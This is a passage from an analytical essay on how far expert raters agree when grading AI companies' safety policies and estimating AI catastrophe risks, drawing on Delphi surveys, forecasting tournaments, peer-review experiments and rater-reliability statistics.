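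The institute leaves the weights open so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. This may be useful in the domain on current harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmark results and one reviewer objected that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". A reviewer who shares that view can give more weight to lawsuits over deaths and less to benchmarks. Fixed weights would probably make the grades agree more, but only because the organisers had decided in advance how much each indicator should count. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across reviewers.

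There is also a reasonable case for keeping each reviewer's grades confidential, since reviewers may grade more frankly if a company can't find out who gave it a failing grade. The institute names all seven reviewers, and several are professors in fields where AI companies fund research, hire students and supply models to study.

But the institute could report reliability without revealing any reviewer's grades. It holds all the grades, so it could publish Krippendorff's alpha for each domain, with a confidence interval. Alpha can be calculated even when some reviewers skipped a domain. With only nine companies the intervals would be wide, but readers would at least learn whether alpha was closer to 0.3 or 0.8.

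### Agreement after discussion

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, publishes its reasoning in far more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria. Each of the 780 scores was one of seven values from 0% to 100%.

One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, while another scored governance. Two more people then reviewed every score, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal".

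Having a reviewer check the first researcher's scores is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement. Suppose a reviewer working alone would have scored 20% of the criteria differently. After seeing the first researcher's scores and reasons, the reviewer decides that three-quarters of those scores are defensible and leaves them. The two now agree on 95% of the criteria. The published scores are also the first researcher's on 95% of the criteria, so they are roughly as reliable as one person's work.

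Discussion can improve scores when one researcher has missed a paragraph in a company's policy and another points it out. Any careful team should end up with the same correction. But researchers may also read the same paragraph and interpret it differently. A criterion that a company has "partially addressed" gets 25%, and one that it has "moderately addressed" gets 50%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary isn't always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. After discussion, one team might therefore settle on 25% and another on 50%.

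Testing how reliable negotiated scores are would require two teams to score the same companies, hold separate discussions and then compare their results. None of the five assessments reports such a test. The two that report agreement rates calculated them from the scores both raters gave before discussion, but the scores they published are the negotiated ones.

An advantage of using one initial scorer for all 12 companies is that a strict scorer lowers every company's score, so the ranking within the area hardly changes. Comparisons between areas are less reliable. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow established practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI is still developing. That may be right, but part of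 the gap could also come from different scoring standards, because different people did the initial scoring in the two areas.

The policies, the criteria and the reasoning behind all 780 of SaferAI's scores are public, so others can test how reliable the scores are. Two outsiders could score a random sample without looking at the published results, then calculate their agreement with each other and with SaferAI.

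One of the first assessments of AI companies already used several experts and made its record public without reporting how often the experts agreed. In autumn 2023, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for AI companies. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 researchers compare six companies' policies with the list. A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for "maybe" meeting it and 0 for failing to meet it.

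At least two people independently assigned and checked each score, and the group put its spreadsheet online so that readers could change the scores and see the effect. A 1, the middle score, could mean either that the company did half of what the government recommended or that the rater couldn't tell. Two raters who both gave a 1 might therefore have disagreed about the company, while two who gave a 1 and a 2 might have differed only in how certain they needed to be. Microsoft scored 75% and OpenAI 74%, a difference of one point out of 84.

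### Narrow questions and broad grades

Raters do not necessarily agree more on yes-or-no questions than on broader scales. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* publishes all the scores from its two assessors, so the two formats can be compared on the same data. The assessors rated two open-source software projects, not companies, on 15 security controls each, from 0 for no control to 3 for a strong one. Their kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the size of a disagreement, and 0.73 with the usual squared penalty.

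Converting their scores to yes-or-no answers has the following effect:

| Version of the scale | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels, exact matches only | 60% | 0.41 |
| Four levels, squared penalty | 60% | 0.73 |
| Is there any control at all? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is the control at level 2 or above? | 83% | 0.63 |

The assessors match more often on the yes-or-no versions, but both kappas are below the 0.73 of the four-level scale with the squared penalty. The four-level scale can show that two assessors who differ by one level still roughly agree. A yes-or-no question loses that information and turns some small differences into complete disagreements. With only 30 scores, these figures are very uncertain (the unweighted kappa has a rough 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.67), but they show no sign that a two-point scale makes raters more reliable.

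Raters seem to agree more when the question is precise. Transparency raters ask whether a company has disclosed a particular fact, and their kappa is around 0.75. The White House raters also answered yes or no, but about matters such as advancing privacy, and their kappa was about 0.5.

The security assessors had unusually precise instructions, which listed the files that counted as evidence for each control. They still gave the same score on only seven of 15 controls for the KServe project and 11 of 15 for the vLLM project. Where the evidence remained ambiguous after a second look, they kept the lower score. This rule produces a single score even if the assessors still disagree.

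Some of the two assessors' disagreements cancelled out in the totals. Both gave vLLM 12 out of 45, although they differed on four controls. Their totals for KServe were 16 and 19. A total of many narrow scores can be more consistent between raters than the individual scores, if neither rater is consistently stricter.

The paper argues that disagreement between assessors is unlikely to affect its risk ratings much, because nearly all of it was within one level. But seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control existed. In the paper's rating system, an attack automatically gets the highest feasibility rating if one of the main defences against that type of attack is missing. A disagreement between 0 and 1 can therefore affect the risk rating more than a disagreement between 1 and 3.

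*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* provides the most relevant measurements of agreement on broad expert judgments. Three psychiatrists rated an AI system's replies in conversations about mental health. The single-rater ICC was below 0.40 on every factor, and averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. These results are clearly worse than those for transparency or security controls. The two sets of results can be compared because, on more than a few dozen items, an absolute-agreement ICC is nearly the same as a kappa with the squared penalty. Agreement should be easier for reviewers of AI companies, because they have pages of organised evidence and the companies range from one with a detailed safety policy to several with none.

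High agreement on broad grades would also need careful interpretation, because reviewers can agree by sharing the same general impression of a company. Anthropic came first in five of the Future of Life Institute's six domains. It may really be ahead in all five, or a good general impression of the company may have raised its grade in each. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very similar scores across unrelated dimensions as a sign of this *halo effect*.

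Precise questions also have a drawback, since they can miss weaknesses in what a company has published. Raters can agree on whether a company has published a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues mostly score items of this sort. But they warn that a company could satisfy the criterion with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A rater who checks only whether the threshold exists would give that company full marks. A panel of experts using their own judgment could mark it down, though they might disagree about how far.

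## How far experts agree on the size of AI risks

Several large panels of experts have estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 without a shared set of documents like the one available to reviewers who grade a company. Panel members often agree about who is most exposed to AI risks, but their estimates of the worst outcomes can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The Delphi panel

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 rated the opacity of AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm.

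For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving a 20% chance of harm at that level by 2030. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to the online charts of MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. In *Severity × Likelihood*, the group explains how it turns each set of points into one score. It numbers the levels from 1 to 5, multiplies each by its probability $p_k$, and adds the results:

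$$S = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

The five risks rated most severe had almost the same score. Dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, power centralisation scored 3.47, and false information scored 3.44. But experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe from these risks ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%.

The score can hide such differences because different beliefs can produce the same number. If an expert puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe", the risk scores 3.5 with no chance of catastrophe. If another puts 40 points on "catastrophic" and 15 on each of the other levels, the risk also scores 3.5.

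Those figures assume that companies and governments continue as they are. Experts also estimated the risks assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them, and their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The researchers described those efforts only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

### When the panel reached consensus

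The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible.

The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority chose the median itself. The paper gives the required majority as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

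Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but some of the difference comes from the consensus rule. Suppose experts' opinions always follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert picks the nearest number on the scale:

| Centre of opinion | Answers within one point of the median | Answers on the median |
|---|---|---|
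| 3 (moderately) | 87% | 38% |
| 4 (highly) | 93% | 38% |
| 5 (extremely) | 93% | 69% |

Opinions are equally spread in all three rows, but only the last row counts as a consensus. The scale stops at 5, so everyone whose opinion lies beyond that point has to answer 5, whereas with a median of 3, answers can differ in both directions.

The researchers set no consensus rule for severity, because each answer was a set of probabilities. They report that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about risks with no track record than about those with some history.

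All the experts, whatever their speciality, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

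Experts could agree on the size of each risk and still scatter their choices. They would do so if they all thought that ten risks were about equally serious, which the nearly tied severity scores make plausible. The two questions also had different raters. Overreliance on AI came eighth among all experts' concerns but 20th in severity, which only experts on that risk had rated.

### Sampling error and the spread of opinion

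Experts in the study gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how much the average might have differed if the researchers had recruited another sample of similar experts. It does not mean that most experts gave an answer between 17% and 26%.

Experts can disagree widely even when the interval around their average is narrow. Suppose that on a panel of 120 experts, 87 say 5% and 33 say 65%. Their average is 21.5%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 26%, almost exactly as in the study, but no expert gave an answer near that interval. With four times as many experts, split in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 19% to 24%, but the two groups would still be just as far apart.

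The published intervals do allow a rough estimate of the spread. A 95% interval for an average is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so if $n$ experts rated a risk,

$$\text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n} \times \text{width of the interval}}{3.92}$$

| Risk | Experts | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
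| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

These estimates assume that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk rated it. They would be a little lower if some didn't. Exact figures could be calculated from the study's raw ratings, which are public.

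In every row, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Since probabilities can't be below zero, many experts must have given low answers and a minority very high ones. An average of 21.5% therefore poorly describes what a typical expert believes.

Sampling error matters too, particularly when judging whether a risk is above the 10% level that the researchers use to compare risks. The interval for false information includes 10%. Environmental harm stayed above that level, at 12%, even with pragmatic mitigations. But only 34 experts rated it, and a different 34 could easily have put it below 10%.

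### Experts and superforecasters

The Delphi panelists were specialists in AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested whether good forecasters would agree with such specialists. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts on various global threats and 89 *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams from June to October, and the institute paid them for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

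Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
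| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Talking hardly helped. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants. One participant commented there that feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question. (In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried participants to find out what divided them.)

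Disagreement over whether AI able to replace human labour will exist by 2070 explains only a small part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that such AI would exist by then. Among those who answered, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

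The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several global risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### The same experts under slow and rapid progress

The institute now runs regular surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping the full range of views among experts and the public. LEAP is broader than the Delphi panel. The 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists, 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

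For the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. This time forecasters answered separately for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and one where it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

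| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2100 row is strikingly close to the tournament's, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. In other words, changing the assumed pace of progress moved one group of experts about as far as the whole gap between the two groups in 2022. If a question doesn't specify the pace, each rater has to assume one, and two raters who would agree about either world can give very different answers. (The 2070 question above specified a date for powerful AI but not how fast it would arrive or what it could do by 2030, which may be why it closed so little of the gap.)

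The gap between experts and superforecasters also disappears when the harm is smaller. LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently don't dismiss AI harm in general. As in the Delphi study, the disagreement is greatest over the most extreme outcomes.

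LEAP asks its panel some questions more than once, so it can also track whether panelists change their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first time LEAP repeated a question, one from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The tenth wave, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, shifted from risks to benefits.

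### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked different respondents slightly different questions about the same outcome. One version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%.

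The second answer should be lower, if anything, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Yet adding a few words to the question doubled the median, perhaps because mentioning a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on timelines. The survey's combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

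Individual answers varied far more than the medians. According to the EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, the 2,778 researchers' estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome ranged from effectively zero to near certainty.

The answer format can affect estimates more than the question's wording. The Persuasion Tournament's organisers also asked members of the public about extinction. Readers of the announcement pointed out that people who answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages, a difference that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected because they had thought more about the topic or about probability. That seems right, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand.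 Measuring the effect on experts would require comparable experts to answer in both formats.

Organisers can also misread their own questions. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised its first LEAP report after readers found an error involving a "metaprediction" question, which asks people to predict how others will answer rather than give their own view.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

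Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but the tournament also included shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
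|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong on all four. But these outcomes shouldn't count as four independent tests, since the same general improvement in language models drove them all. The forecasters also don't underestimate all technology. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off on that question.

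An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

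This is some evidence for the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe, because both groups considered extinction more likely if powerful AI arrived. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 should probably now expect powerful AI sooner, and so raise their estimate of the risk. But a forecaster who was wrong about benchmark scores could still be right that a more capable AI would be unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

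The tournament data don't settle whose view of long-term risk deserves more trust. Across all the resolved questions in their fields, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individual accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. The lack of correlation isn't surprising, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. If the scores mostly reflect luck, they can't be used to judge forecasts for 2100.

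In another test, the institute had participants predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters already knew and had debated one another, so high scores may partly reflect belonging to a small community.

### Who chooses to answer

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The remaining 109 participants came through other routes, including a public self-nomination form.

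If worried experts are more likely to volunteer, they can raise a panel's average a lot. Suppose one expert in five thinks a catastrophe is 40% likely and the rest think it is 5% likely, so the average across all experts is 12%. If 30% of the worried experts respond but only 10% of the others do, worried experts make up 43% of the panel and its average is 20%. Inviting ten times as many people would still give an average of 20% if the response rates stayed the same.

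The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* notes that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, gave much higher estimates of AI risk. A panel of different but equally successful forecasters might therefore have given estimates closer to the experts'.

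### Different definitions of catastrophe

The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's AI experts gave AI as a whole a 0.35% chance of causing one by the same year, about one-sixtieth as high. Most of that difference may be unrelated to what the two panels believe.

| Panel | What counts | By | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
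| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to society | 2030 | Mean | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Median | 0.35% |
| LEAP, experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Median | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median | 62% |
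| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median | 5% or 10% |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. An outcome could also meet that study's criteria without any deaths, through financial loss or the collapse of democracy. The Delphi study also reports means, while the others report medians. In the invented panel of 120 experts above, the mean was 21.5% and the median was 5%, so reporting the mean instead of the median would by itself make the estimate about four times as high.

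Differences in definition don't fully explain the disagreement, however. LEAP's experts gave its smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 16% by 2031, though a product of medians is only approximate. Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet LEAP's definition. Yet the Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, and by an earlier date.

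The Delphi study's experts may have been more worried than LEAP's, or they may have counted harms that LEAP's experts left out. LEAP asked about an event, whereas the Delphi study asked about harm over five years, which could include losses that build up gradually. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report about $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, and more in later years, even if AI progresses slowly. Five years at that rate would total $125 billion, which is "catastrophic" on the Delphi scale even without a single large disaster.

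How much of that money belongs in an estimate of AI risk depends on whether the rater counts all cybercrime that involves AI or only the crime that wouldn't have happened without it. One of the Delphi participants similarly asked whether "harm" meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI. A reader of Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they would change little, some of the experts may have been estimating the total risk in a world where AI is involved in most things.

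## Why raters disagree

When one expert gives a company a B and another gives it a D, one of them may grade every company more strictly, have a particular objection to this one, or have been tired when grading it. They may have read different documents or understood the question differently, as the Delphi experts could have done with the word "harm". They may also agree on every fact but disagree about what a good company should do. Adding raters helps with only some of these causes.

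### Splitting up the variation

*Generalizability theory*, a statistical approach to measurements that depend on raters and occasions, separates some of these causes by the pattern they leave in the scores. It takes the model behind the intraclass correlation and divides the leftover part in two:

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + r_i + c_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Rater $j$ gives item $i$ the score $x_{ijt}$ on occasion $t$. As before, $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is the item's quality and $c_j$ is the rater's severity. $p_{ij}$ is the rater's lasting reaction to that item, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same item again. In a *noise audit*, where an organisation has several people judge the same cases separately, $c_j$ is usually called level noise, $p_{ij}$ pattern noise and $e_{ijt}$ occasion noise.

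If $J$ raters each score every item $T$ times, and their errors are independent, the variance of an item's average score is

$$\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_p^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{JT}$$

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the large AI research conference NeurIPS in 2014, fitted a similar model to about 6,000 reviewers' scores from that year (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The variance was 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' severity, and 1.27 for everything else. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so they could not divide the 1.27 further. The table's split into 0.87 for lasting opinion and 0.40 for day-to-day variation is therefore an assumption.

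| Source of variation | One reviewer, once | Three reviewers, once each | One reviewer, three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Severity | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Reaction to the particular paper | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Day-to-day variation | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Share due to the paper | 46% | 72% | 51% |

Adding two reviewers helps much more than having the same reviewer rate two more times, because one reviewer applies the same severity and opinions each time.

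A large enough panel can remove only some kinds of disagreement, although the formula makes it look as if it could remove them all. When raters understand a question differently, a large panel only produces a stable mixture of their answers. Suppose 60% of experts take a question to be about all harm that involves AI and answer 40%, while the rest take it to be about the harm that AI adds and answer 5%. A panel of thousands will average 26%, which is not the answer to either question. Differences in values also produce a mixture, and the average then depends on how many people the organisers recruit from each group. Errors from missing information average out only if different raters lack different information.

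### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence also sent about a tenth of the 2014 submissions to two separate committees. The committees made opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. This time the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.34. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Agreement was even lower on which papers deserved special presentations. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists.

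Averaging several reviewers helped less in 2014 than the variances suggest it should. With severity removed and three reviewers on each committee, the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

but the actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. (Cortes and Lawrence compare it with a prediction of 0.50, but that is the expected correlation between two single reviewers.) One possible explanation is that members of a committee discuss each paper and come to share one another's errors. Most papers had only one committee, so the model would have counted a shared error as part of the paper's quality. In 2021 the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Whatever discussion did for agreement within a committee, it barely brought the two committees closer together.

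Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs responsible for the 203 split papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% sided with the other committee. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Those committees would probably have agreed given the same information.

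Reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Across all 882 papers, raw agreement was 95.6%, but kappa was only 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag, so the disagreement was partly about what the question meant.

### The same rater nine months later

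Measuring day-to-day variation requires people to rate the same thing twice. Security professionals did this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023). In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), users answer eight questions about a software flaw, and a formula turns their answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each score corresponds to a severity level from "none" to "critical".

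The researchers surveyed 196 CVSS users, and nine months later 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again. Of those 59, 68% changed at least one severity rating. In total, 51 of 118 ratings changed (43%), with 24 going down and 27 going up, so the users hadn't all become stricter or more lenient. A careless minority doesn't seem to be responsible either. If every user had an independent 43% chance of changing each rating, about 68% would change at least one of the two, which matches the observed share.

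These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose types that experienced users found difficult. A small change in the score can also move a flaw into another severity level.

In the first survey, users also often read the same question differently. For an attack hidden in a web page, 58% said that the victim has to take some action. Others disagreed, apparently because they didn't count visiting the page as an action. The official examples imply that it does count, but 30% of users had never consulted the documentation. For all five flaws tested, users also split roughly 60–40 on whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component.

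People who knew the official rules of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scored better, but years of experience with it made no measurable difference. At least one user chose an obviously wrong answer to bring the total down to a level that felt right. A rubric with many narrow questions can't prevent raters from adjusting their answers to reach the total they want.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

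*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* is the clearest example of raters disagreeing despite careful preparation. The researchers had four AI models write 360 replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric together and practising on examples, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening.

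The psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every subject and generally a little more on the most dangerous ones, a difference the researchers emphasise. The psychiatrists' scores had a mean absolute deviation of 0.60 points on replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on ADHD. Disagreement was marginally greatest on replies about hallucinations. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

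In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared whether the person would seek help, so a safe but cold reply could fail. Psychiatrist C worried that a reply might suit one culture and be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores overall.

Raters A and C scored boundaries differently because they applied different standards. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. A's average score was 3.8, and C's was 2.1.

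The variance model would treat this mostly as a difference in severity, because C gave all the replies similar scores. Krippendorff's alpha was negative (−0.20), but a steady gap between raters is enough to cause that when the items differ little, so it doesn't mean A and C ranked the replies in opposite orders. A statistician who saw only the scores might conclude that C was a harsh marker and adjust C's scores upwards, which would hide a disagreement over what an AI system owes its users.

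It is unclear how far this applies to other panels, because there were only three raters, all trained in the United States, and only one for each approach. The evidence that their principles explained the scores would be stronger if a second safety-first psychiatrist had agreed with A much more than with C. The psychiatrists were interviewed after scoring, so they could easily have found principles to fit the scores they had already given. None of them rated a reply twice, so the day-to-day variation is unknown, though it can hardly explain 332 identical scores. The researchers also cite C's high harm scores as a sign of a consistent outlook, but they describe the scale inconsistently, so it is unclear whether a high score meant more harm or less.

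Low agreement also occurs outside psychiatry. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two expert reviewers rated 75 packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for medical research. The ICC was 0.300, and the reviewers disagreed about how ready 48 of the packages (64%) were for release. They disagreed on all 15 packages for academic writing but on only one of 15 for designing research protocols. They had also disagreed on all 12 packages that were eventually rejected. This was partly because the rule for settling disagreements favoured the more cautious verdict when the two were far apart, but there was also no package that both reviewers wanted to reject.

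### People who worry about AI and people who don't

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, and some readers suspected that the two sides had not fully understood each other. The institute tested this with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

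In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 the participants debated online and held one-on-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

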